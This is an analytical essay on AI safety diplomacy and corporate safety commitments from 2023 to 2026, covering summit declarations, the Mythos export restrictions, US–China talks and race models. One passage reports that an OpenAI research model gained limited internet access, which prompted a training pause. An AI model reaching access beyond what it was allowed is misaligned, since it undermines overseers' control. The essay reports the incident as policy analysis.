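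The administration had asked for such studies in July, in a plan called *Winning the Race*. Most of the plan's more than 90 proposed actions were meant to remove regulations, speed up the construction of data centres and promote American AI abroad. Officials were to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidance on AI risk. But they were also to test the most capable models for threats to national security, fund research on how to understand and control AI systems, and make it harder to order dangerous genetic material. Biden's officials had worried about several of the same threats. The Trump administration kept the parts of safety policy that it could describe as security and dropped most of the parts about discrimination and false information.

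### New Delhi, and how the declarations changed

India named the fourth meeting the AI Impact Summit. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as big on investment and "thinner on binding commitments". The New Delhi Declaration came out on 21 February 2026, a day late, and this time Britain, China and the United States all supported it. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 supporters.

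The table shows how many times certain words occur in each joint text, excluding titles and headings. "Risk" includes "risks" and "risk-based". The last column gives the combined count for "growth", "innovation" and "opportunity", including plurals.

| Text | Signatories | "Risk" | "Safety" | "Growth", "innovation" or "opportunity" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | 18 | 12 | 7 |
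| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | 22 | 18 | 7 |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries and two organisations | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries and two organisations | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The texts differ in length, but by far too little to explain a fall from 18 or 22 to zero. More surprisingly, words about growth did not become more common. Governments had been enthusiastic about the benefits of AI from the start, and the first sentence of the Bletchley Declaration is about "enormous global opportunities". They later stopped mentioning the dangers alongside the benefits, and wrote instead about access to computing power, skills, energy and scientific research.

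The contents of the summit texts changed in the same way as the word counts, which are a crude measure because a government can mention risk often and do nothing about it. At Bletchley the signatories had warned of catastrophic harm. In Seoul the ministers named the abilities that would make a model dangerous and planned to define thresholds. The Paris text, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published with the list of signatories, has no thresholds, and the one risk it mentions is to "information integrity". It also commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on safety.

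The signatories in New Delhi recognised "the importance of security in AI systems" and recommended voluntary measures led by industry. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in their declaration. Companies also made new promises. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* reports that one was to gather evidence on how people use AI and how it affects jobs and productivity. Such evidence would be useful, but gathering it would not stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model.

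Group size may be part of the explanation, since a bigger group might be expected to agree on less, but it cannot be all of it. The Seoul leaders' declaration had the fewest signatories, 11, and mentioned risk only four times. The next day, the signatories' ministers met with 17 more governments and produced the most detailed text of the series.

### How many companies kept their word

Four more companies joined the Seoul commitments after the summit, bringing the total to 20. By December 2025, 12 of them had published a safety framework for severe risks, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from the AI-testing non-profit METR. Ten of those 12 were among the original 16 signatories. Of the other six original signatories, Mistral, Inflection AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had not published a framework, IBM had only summarised its existing practices,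 and Samsung's framework was about AI on its devices. The two Chinese companies that joined later, 01.AI and MiniMax, had not published anything either, so *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all three Chinese signatories among those that broke the promise.

The deadline seems to have helped. The November update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that more than half of the 12 frameworks date from 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and others published theirs within about a week of the Paris summit. Some of this work was hasty, and xAI offered only a draft. In the month of the summit, the Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, concluded that most of the 16 signatories had not fully kept the promise.

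*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the 12 published frameworks with the way industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. It scored each one on 65 criteria, such as whether the company had defined how much risk it would accept and who could veto a release. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

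Those industries have had decades to develop their methods, so the AI companies' low scores were unsurprising. It is fairer to compare the companies with each other. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining the risk they would tolerate, the central promise in Seoul. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. Seven scored zero on internal audits. Several measured risk by comparison with their competitors. OpenAI, for instance, wrote in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It attached conditions, including a public announcement. Still, if every company had such a clause, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them.

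Stelling and colleagues judged only what the companies had written down, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than on paper. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and publishing the safety information weeks later. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

Nobody could punish a company for breaking the Seoul promises, but legislators soon turned parts of them into law. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful models can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give a safety framework to the EU's AI Office. In September 2025, California passed a law that requires large developers to publish frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for violating them. Stelling and colleagues warn that it is unclear what would count as a violation.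 Most of the promises are so vague that a prosecutor might struggle to prove a violation.

### Failure, relocation or a change of government

The best evidence that safety diplomacy failed is that ministers in Seoul said they wanted proposals for the governments' thresholds within nine months, but neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi one contains any. No government has had to explain why, and the companies that ignored the publication deadline suffered no penalty beyond some bad press. But the Bletchley countries had promised little more than to study the risks together and meet again, and they did both. Calling the process a failure therefore means judging it by a standard that its founders avoided setting.

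Much of the work moved from the leaders' meetings to technical bodies. Britain's institute was bigger and busier in 2025 than in the year of the Bletchley summit, and scientists led by Bengio published the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) shortly before the New Delhi summit. RUSI's commentary on the Paris summit had described a similar shift on a smaller scale, with political momentum fading in the main hall while researchers at side events reported progress.

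An institute can find a weakness and persuade a company to fix it, but unlike political leaders, it cannot set a deadline for an entire industry. Velasco and colleagues argue that the regular summits strengthened the safety teams inside companies, which is plausible given how many frameworks appeared just before the Paris summit. After Paris, the companies had no similar date to work towards. The institutes also depended on politicians for money and on companies for access. In December 2025, the members of their network replaced "AI safety institutes" in its name with "advanced AI measurement, evaluation and science".

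Changes of government explain much of what happened in Washington. Biden's order survived until the day he left office, and it is hard to imagine his vice president giving Vance's speech. But the French had chosen "action" over "safety" while Biden was still president, and the United States did not sign the statement that dropped the language about risk. The mood among executives may have turned earlier. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) analysed 14 texts by leading figures in AI and found that uncritical faith in technology generally increased after ChatGPT's launch, although opinions also became more polarised. Fourteen texts are too few to prove much, and they cannot show that governments paid attention to such views.

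Britain's experience suggests that the shift from safety to growth did not depend entirely on who was in office. In opposition, Peter Kyle had called for binding rules on companies that developed powerful models. Labour promised them in its manifesto and won a large majority. Kyle then spent 14 months as technology secretary, but the government had still not introduced a bill by the time of the New Delhi summit.

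## New alarms in 2026: renewed talks and companies that ask for restraint

In April 2026, about two months after the New Delhi summit, Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that it would not release to the general public because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Over the next seven months, the US government restricted two of Anthropic's newer models and then lifted the restrictions, American and Chinese officials resumed talks on AI, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for restraint. These months make a useful comparison with 2023, when, in the usual account, companies raced while governments talked.

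### Mythos and the American restrictions

A flaw in a web browser can be repaired or exploited, so it matters who finds it first. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts that Anthropic gave Mythos to a group of trusted companies and agencies so that they could repair their own systems and browsers, an effort it called Project Glasswing. In 2022 Anthropic had held back its first chatbot without telling the public. This time the public knew what the company was withholding, and the European Union negotiated for weeks before Anthropic offered it access in early June.

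The EU lost that access within days. On 12 June the Trump administration issued an export control directive that banned non-US nationals from using two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered security specialists in allied countries and foreign employees of American companies. The next day Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, presumably because it could not check users' nationalities. On 26 June the company said that the government would let it release Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies. The Commerce Department removed the restrictions on 30 June, and by the next day people around the world could use Fable 5, which Anthropic said had stronger safeguards.

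At Bletchley, governments had gained the chance to test models but no power to stop a release. Now the US government had in effect taken two products off the market for more than two weeks without passing a new law. It used export controls, which it had already been using to keep advanced chips out of China.

That choice suggests that the administration was thinking about rivals at least as much as about safety. A ban by nationality shuts out British and Japanese testers without stopping American criminals. Chatham House pointed out that excluding allies and foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence that everyone would need in a shared crisis, and that restrictions just before release do not slow the development of the next model. The government was also still fighting Anthropic in court over a separate matter. Earlier in the year, the Department of War had labelled the company a "supply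 chain risk", the first time an American company had received that label.

In an executive order on 2 June, officials asked AI companies to voluntarily submit their models for safety testing 30 days before general release. The period had reportedly been 90 days until lobbying, possibly by companies, shortened it. Three days later, officials directed government agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limited how officials could use their technology. OpenAI at first released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request.

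Biden's executive order, since revoked, had not let officials delay a product. Trump's administration was now intervening more forcefully than Biden's had, but less consistently. Companies could have planned around Biden's reporting rule, but not around a ban that lasted 18 days.

### Washington and Beijing start talking again

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. He and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, the first since the meeting in Geneva two years earlier. The Chinese foreign ministry's announcement, carried in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), contained no agenda. But Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors", which include terrorists and criminal gangs.

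Mythos may have helped bring this about. An essay from one of China's oldest foreign policy institutes, published on the day Trump arrived, named the model as an example of how fast AI was advancing and argued that only China and the United States could lead the world towards managing the risks. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* includes the essay and the views of several university researchers. Bessent's stated aim is also consistent with concern about a model that can break into computer systems. But neither government has said Mythos was the reason, and Chinese scholars had been asking for talks since January.

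Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought that a sweeping agreement was unrealistic, and proposed narrow projects such as joint exercises and a way to report incidents. She worried, among other things, that a country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. If an American company lost control of a software agent that then damaged a power grid in China, Chinese officials would see a cyberattack coming from the United States. A quick message explaining the accident and how to stop the agent might prevent retaliation, but the officials would have to believe it, and a real attacker could send the same message. An alert system therefore works best between officials who already know one another.

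Bessent had expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took four months. In July Reuters reported that they were planned for September, and Quartz (2026) reported that China wanted technical discussions instead of political ones. Both countries were also recruiting allies. At a conference in Shanghai that month, 29 countries agreed to found a new AI cooperation organisation with its headquarters there, as a rival to Pax Silica, an American-led group of 35. Xi presented China as the leading advocate of open-source AI.

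That position is hard to reconcile with Bessent's aim, because models that anyone can download are the easiest for non-state actors to obtain. Chinese authorities were themselves discussing whether to limit foreign access to their most capable models. Some Chinese commentators also doubted American motives, saying that Washington wanted to talk because it feared it was losing (Asia Times, 2026).

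The September talks went ahead as part of wider trade negotiations. On 20 September Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, spent about eight hours at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). The two sides agreed to meet again. China's official summary, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), had one sentence on AI and did not mention the proposal.

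*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the negotiators left chip export controls out of the discussion. American officials had refused to negotiate over the controls in Geneva as well. This time the Chinese government continued the talks anyway, perhaps because it now had more to fear from the models themselves, or because it wanted the trade agreement that was part of the same negotiations.

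Trump received Xi at the White House on 24 September. Their meetings ended the next day, and that afternoon Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the leaders had reached no formal agreement on AI. Late that night, the White House announced that the two countries had established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and would set up a channel for reporting incidents. China confirmed both points on 26 September.

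The two governments described the dialogue in separate texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. The American text called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence", and the White House said both sides had agreed to use that term. The Chinese text used "AI" throughout. More importantly, neither text defined an incident or specified how much a government would have to reveal about one, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out at once in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. An honest warning might reveal to a rival what a country's best model can do and how its safeguards failed, so each government has a reason to define incidents narrowly.

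Progress was slow after that. In early November Bessent said the governments also planned to share good practice in testing models before release, but he gave no date for starting the incident channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Both governments had promised another session of the dialogue by the end of that month, but neither appears to have announced that it took place.

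Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called on the two countries to deal with security risks together and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

The next day Bessent announced an agreement that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, which he considered one of the trip's main achievements. In 2024 Biden and Xi had affirmed this only for nuclear weapons, so the new agreement could be much broader. How much broader is unclear. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes a CNBC interview in which he first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major" operations. A drone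 that picks its own target might violate an agreement that covers any military decision but not one that covers only major operations. Bessent mentioned other safeguards but did not say how either country would check that the other was complying.

### A summit in Barbados

Four days after the Shenzhen meeting, the United Nations and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Safety was back in the title after being absent in Paris and New Delhi. The organisers expected about 150 participants, roughly as many as at Bletchley, and planned no negotiated text. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted to discuss a framework that countries could use to build their own safety institutions. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said the framework was neither a treaty nor a regulation, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace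 capacity to respond* (2026). The organisers left out military uses of AI, as the Bletchley countries had in their declaration.

Gill said that 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's main week in September, up from three in 2017. The comparison starts five years before ChatGPT's release, so it does not show how much of the increase came afterwards. The count also gives a leader who mentioned a worry about jobs in one sentence the same weight as one who proposed a law.

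The number of governments signing appeals is a better guide. By the time of the summit, 32 states and the European Commission had signed a call by Norway and Finland for control of frontier models. Another appeal, from a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron, had the support of 17 states and 10 AI developers. Macron had also hosted the February 2025 summit that dropped most of the language about risk.

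The Bridgetown meeting also gave attention to countries that had played only a minor part in 2023. Gill cited World Bank figures of 500 computer security incident response teams in rich countries and six in low-income countries. A government without such a team could make only limited use of an alert about a dangerous model. The United States planned to send a senior diplomat and China was expected to send experts, so the two countries that build most of the largest models were taking part at a lower level than in their own talks.

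### Companies that asked for restraint

In February 2026 Anthropic loosened a pledge it had made in 2023 to stop training more capable models if its safety measures did not keep up. The pledge had distinguished it from its competitors. The new policy allowed for delay in fewer cases, mainly when Anthropic believed both that it was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The company argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace of development.

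In June, Anthropic repeated its call for a global pause in AI development, which Chatham House judged unacceptable to the Trump administration. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also become impatient with governments. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello while an army cuts down his forest.

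The warnings became more urgent in September. An Anthropic researcher resigned in protest over risks he considered reckless, and a leading safety researcher at the company wrote that AI had a 10% chance of killing all humans within a decade. Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, scaled back its development and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) collects these statements. On 23 September the heads of both companies briefed the UN Security Council, and the next evening Altman attended the White House dinner for Xi.

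By then, OpenAI had paused some of its work twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. In November, the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* that a research model had gained limited access to the internet. When the work resumed, OpenAI trained its frontier models without a live internet connection.

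The second pause was much narrower than the industry-wide one that the open letter had requested in March 2023. OpenAI stopped alone for eleven days in response to a specific failure, and resumed when it was satisfied with its own repairs. It acted responsibly by stopping to fix a fault, but it was not calling for AI development to slow down.

The pause is still better evidence of concern than the one-sentence statement on extinction that Altman signed in 2023, because OpenAI gave something up. The sacrifice was probably modest, since the company could use many of the idle chips to serve customers and eleven days is a short time even in this industry.

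Sceptics have good reasons to look for other motives. A general slowdown would help the leading companies by making it harder for competitors to catch up. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like a company that appears to be in control of its technology. But companies seldom attract shareholders by saying their product might kill everyone, and researchers don't raise their employer's value by resigning.

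The exception that both companies' supporters make for China is more troubling. When he announced his slowdown, Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk". If that happened, Anthropic would have an argument for speeding up again. The warning may be sincere, but it also means that the slowdown depends on what Chinese companies do, and they have not promised to wait.

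This makes Anthropic's changes of position look less contradictory. In February its policy allowed it to delay when it was ahead, in June it asked everyone to stop, and in September it slowed down while warning about the competitors behind it. All three positions follow from the belief that restraint is worthwhile only if it doesn't let someone else take the lead. Amodei had described the same problem years earlier, when he compared the decision to hold back Claude to a prisoner's dilemma.

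### Which roles had changed

The American president and the two chief executives reversed roles between 2023 and 2026. In May 2023 Biden pressed Altman and Amodei on safety, and neither man had signed the pause letter. In September 2026 both men were slowing some of their work, while Trump told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins". On the day of Xi's visit, Trump wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took this as a sign that he still opposed guardrails.

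Trump's administration acted less consistently than his remarks suggest. The president rejected global rules while his officials negotiated with China and improvised their own rules. Bessent proposed the incident channel, and the Commerce Department had kept two American models from foreign users. Biden's government had also both raced and talked, though Biden spoke far more warmly about safety.

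Xi's appeals for human control also fit China's existing policy. Its government had signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and had been regulating chatbots since that summer. It was also still promoting its AI industry. The day before he urged Trump to cooperate on safety, Xi told business leaders in Shenzhen that large AI models had "emerged in large numbers" (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*).

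The companies' calls for restraint had little visible effect on how much the industry was building. Most of that autumn's capital spending went to orders placed before the warnings, so it does not show that anyone ignored them. But a company that expected a long slowdown would have reason to cancel or postpone some of its future orders, and in October the largest spenders were still adding to their commitments.

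Governments were still competing for a strategic lead. Bessent said in November that American laboratories needed to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. In the same interview, he insisted that the agreement on military decisions had nothing to do with competition. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe, but would find it very difficult to take strong action together because they valued AI so highly as a means of competing.

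In 2026, as in 2023, new US chip controls took effect within days of talks between the American and Chinese presidents. In November 2023 a tighter set took effect two days after Biden and Xi agreed to discuss the risks of AI. On the Monday before the Shenzhen meeting in 2026, the Commerce Department announced new limits on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the limits took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met.

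## Why companies raced while governments talked: the explanations compared

For much of 2023, companies raced while governments talked. Google and Microsoft rushed out chatbots, and Britain organised a summit. But a government can do both, as when it discusses AI risks with its rival on the day its new chip restrictions take effect.

There are five main explanations for why companies raced while governments talked. Companies may have raced because they kept the profits from moving fast while other people bore most of the harm. Companies and governments may have learned different things from ChatGPT's launch. A summit without binding rules may have been the quickest and easiest response open to a government. Experts and company heads may have brought a ready plan to a prime minister who wanted one. Or the difference may be smaller than it looks, because governments were racing too and events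 after the launch caused the most serious talks. Several of these could be true together, so the test of each is whether it explains something the others do not.

### Profits for the company, harm for everyone else

A company that releases a product first keeps most of the extra profit, but if the product misleads people or helps criminals, most of the harm falls on others. A government answers to those people, so it has more reason to worry about the harm. If this explains the difference, we would expect companies to speed up when a rival threatens their income, and seldom to slow down alone, even when their own staff see dangers.

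The companies behaved much like that in 2022 and 2023. Google kept LaMDA from the public while no rival threatened its search business, then released Bard less than four months after ChatGPT appeared, against the advice of two of its own reviewers. Competition can explain why Google changed, but the fact that other people bore most of the harm from Bard in 2023 cannot, because they would also have borne most of the harm from LaMDA in 2021.

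Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the two motives with a model in which three laboratories each decide how much of their computing power to devote to making their AI more capable. Moving faster improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize but raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three. Each laboratory counts only its own share of that loss. In the model, competing laboratories get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months with a 75% risk of catastrophe, compared with 69 months and a risk of about 4% under a common rule.

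When Gan removes the competition for the prize but leaves each laboratory ignoring the harm to the others, more than 90% of that difference in risk disappears. The figure depends on which motive Gan removes first. Averaged over both orders, competition accounts for 65% of the difference, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. Gan also set the strength of the competition so that the laboratories would put half their computing power into research. The percentages therefore illustrate how the two motives can combine and don't measure the behavior of real companies.

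### A model of the race

Companies might race even if they bore all the harm from a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum, µ. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

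Suppose no team knows its own capability or its rivals', and all *n* teams choose the same level of safety, *s*. Each then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises that chance by ε/µ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than a rival's win, so its expected gain is ε*se*/µ. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk of ε, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = µ/*en*. If µ/*en* is 1 or more, they take every precaution.

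With two teams and µ and *e* both equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If there are two teams and each minds the other's success half as much, both take every precaution and the risk falls to zero. In all these cases, a disaster leaves the winner with nothing, so making companies pay for the harm they cause might not be enough to stop a race.

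If the two teams can see each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. ChatGPT's launch gave companies something like this knowledge, since they could all try OpenAI's chatbot and compare it with their own.

The model assumes that the first powerful AI settles everything, which fits fears about artificial general intelligence better than it fits search engines. Google was behind in early 2023 but had caught up enough by late 2025 to frighten OpenAI. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) fits the launches more closely. In its model, two firms have products that become better and safer with time, and the first to release gets more than half the market. If both planned to release on the same day, either could gain by going a moment earlier, so both release sooner than a monopolist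 would. OpenAI similarly brought its chatbot's release forward when it heard rumours of Anthropic's.

### When states race as well

An invented example shows how the same technology could make firms race and states hold back. Two firms each choose to be careful or fast. They earn 50 each if both are careful and 30 each if both are fast. If only one is fast, it earns 70 and its careful rival earns 10. Each firm belongs to a different state. Each state values the outcome at its own firm's profit, minus 25 for each fast firm in either state, because a dangerous model can do damage across borders. In the last row of the table, a state also gains an amount L if only its own firm is fast, and loses L if only the rival firm is.

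| What one side gets | Both careful | It alone is fast | Its rival alone is fast | Both fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 50 | 70 | 10 | 30 |
| State | 50 | 45 | −15 | −20 |
| State that values a lead at L | 50 | 45 + L | −15 − L | −20 |

A firm earns 20 more by being fast, whatever its rival does. Without the lead, its state always prefers it to be careful, because speeding up brings the country 20 in profit and 25 in harm. The firm would choose to be careful on its own only if a fine or a liability law made it bear more than 20 of that 25.

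When a strategic lead is at stake, speeding up is worth L more to a state, because it either wins the lead or denies it to the rival. If L is above 5, each state does better by speeding up, whatever the other does. Both then end up with −20, although they would each get 50 if both took care.

Below 5, the two states would have little to negotiate, since each would restrain its own firm anyway. Above 5, each has reason both to want an agreement and to break it. States can therefore hold safety talks while racing each other, and the talks may even be a sign of a race.

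Nobody can measure L, but some officials clearly think it is high. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the country could not pause because China would not, and that if China pulled ahead, "then nothing else matters". Eight days later the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China, as Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop*, and on 20 September Bessent proposed the incident alerts. A state with a high L would do the same things, though Bessent may have been inconsistent.

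A state may also fear falling behind more than it wants to get ahead. Suppose the state that wins a lead gains only 3 from it, while the other loses 10. If its rival is careful, a state now gets 48 from racing and 50 from care, so it stays careful. If its rival races, it gets −20 from racing and −25 from care, so it races too. Each does best by copying the other. Talks can achieve much more here than in the first version, because a state that trusts its rival to be careful has no reason to cheat.

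Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find both situations in a fuller model of two states, in which racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. States are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. As they come to fear a catastrophe more, they move towards a situation in which pausing is stable if each trusts the other, and eventually to one in which both pause whether or not they trust each other. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a pause, and the team chose the 15% figure from surveys of experts. But greater expected harm also makes racing less attractive in the simpler example. If a fast firm does 40 of harm instead of 25, a lead must be worth more than 20, not 5, before a state races.

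### Were governments really different?

If the contrast between companies and governments is overstated, governments should have been competing before and during their talks, and their talks with rivals should have followed new alarms. American policy fits this explanation well. The United States imposed its chip controls almost eight weeks before ChatGPT's release and tightened them fifteen days before the Bletchley summit. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but it did not become law. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* recounts that the ban's supporters warned America would lose to China without it. France had also opposed binding European rules, partly to protect Mistral.

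Rivals have often cooperated on dangerous technology without ending their rivalry. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, explain that both countries wanted to avoid an accident and that the designs gave away little about the weapons. The paper distinguishes coordination, in which countries state common aims and pursue them separately, from collaboration, in which they do a piece of work together. In these terms, the ministers in Seoul coordinated, while British and American testers collaborated when they examined a model together. The United States and China have mostly coordinated, as one might expect while both still hope to win.

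Some governments, however, behaved differently from companies. China's rules of July 2023 made its chatbot companies pass security assessments while trying to catch up with OpenAI. The EU finished its AI Act despite France's objections, and Britain paid for a testing institute that did nothing to speed up British AI. The claim that governments raced too is therefore much stronger for the United States than for Britain or the EU.

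Whether later events caused the talks also depends on which talks one means. In May 2026, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research institution in Washington, argued for discussing AI with China and cited the software flaws that Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had found, but no such discovery preceded the Bletchley summit.

### What the launch told each side

Companies and governments learned different things from ChatGPT's launch. Google's researchers already knew how such a system worked, but they learned that huge numbers of people wanted one. Politicians learned that machines could write fluently and that voters had noticed. If this difference in information explains why companies raced while governments talked, companies should have reacted as soon as they saw how many people were using ChatGPT. Governments should have needed longer, because the number of users is little evidence of how dangerous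 a product is.

The timing supports this explanation. Google's managers declared a "code red" within three weeks of ChatGPT's release, whereas presidents and prime ministers took about five months to turn to the risks. The earlier release of DALL-E is also a useful comparison, because it showed what AI could do but not that nearly everyone would use it, and both companies and governments reacted much less strongly.

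British policy is harder to explain this way. GPT-4 was already out when ministers said in late March 2023 that new rules would be premature, yet by June they were planning a safety summit. In between, they received a great deal of advice about what the technology meant but fairly little new direct evidence about it.

The same information about a model's capability can support different policies. An official who sees an impressive model may worry that it is dangerous or that a rival will soon have a better one.

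### Was a summit the quick option?

Laws take years to draft and pass, while countries can agree on a declaration in a few months if it obliges them to do very little. If governments talked because talking was quick, non-binding measures should have come before laws.

| Measure | Months after ChatGPT's launch | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's order to OpenAI, March 2023 | 4 | Yes |
| G7 agreement to take stock of generative AI, May 2023 | 6 | No |
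| Companies' promises to the White House, July 2023 | 8 | No |
| China's rules for generative AI, in force August 2023 | 8½ | Yes |
| Biden's executive order, October 2023 | 11 | Yes |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 11 | No |
| EU's AI Act, in force August 2024 | 20 | Yes |

Italy's regulator took the earliest measure, which was binding, and could act quickly because it already had a privacy law to enforce. The Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement, was one of the slowest measures. China wrote new rules for its companies in less time than governments took to agree on the declaration.

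The argument is stronger for joint action by countries. Nobody could have negotiated a treaty in eleven months, so speed helps explain why the joint response contained no obligations, but not why Britain wanted a joint response. A quick declaration also doesn't mean that governments were keeping up with the technology. In 2026, Amodei thought that even the promising early steps were "at least a year out of step" with AI's progress.

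### A plan in search of a host

The idea of a policy window comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who argued that problems and solutions develop separately. One of his examples is the creation in the early 1970s of US health maintenance organisations, a form of private health insurance. Public spending on health care was a long-standing problem, and the head of a policy group already had a scheme for competing private insurers when politicians wanted a solution, according to *Classifying Problem and Solution Framing in Congressional Social Media* (2026).

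If this explanation holds for 2023, each government should have chosen a plan that was already available and that suited the people in power. Most governments did. The EU was already negotiating the AI Act and added general-purpose models to it. Italy had its privacy law, and China had been drawing up rules for algorithms. Britain had rejected new legislation, but Altman, Amodei and Hassabis suggested a summit to Sunak, who wanted a role for his country after Brexit. The other explanations cannot easily account for why governments responded so differently to the same chatbot.

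A plan alone was not enough to make governments act. The pause letter offered them a detailed proposal with tens of thousands of signatures, but no government adopted it. The House of Lords had proposed a summit in 2018, and ministers had not pursued it. Advocates succeeded in 2023 where their plan required little of the host government and gave it something it wanted, so this explanation depends partly on governments' incentives.

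Kingdon's theory is also easy to apply too broadly, because anyone looking back at a new policy can find a problem, a proposal and a willing politician. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (2025) points out that in the Gulf monarchies the rulers' own plans shape all three. Sunak had less power than a Gulf ruler, but he too helped to create the political will that the theory treats as a separate factor. The evidence that advocates mattered in Britain is mainly the order of events between March and June and how closely the summit resembled what the three executives had suggested.

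### If OpenAI had not launched in November

It is much easier to imagine ChatGPT launching later than never launching. For no such chatbot to appear, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta would all have had to keep theirs private for years, although each could gain by releasing one first. With a later launch, OpenAI might have released an assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023, and Google's chatbot would probably have come a few months later than it did. The companies would very probably still have been racing by the summer of 2023.

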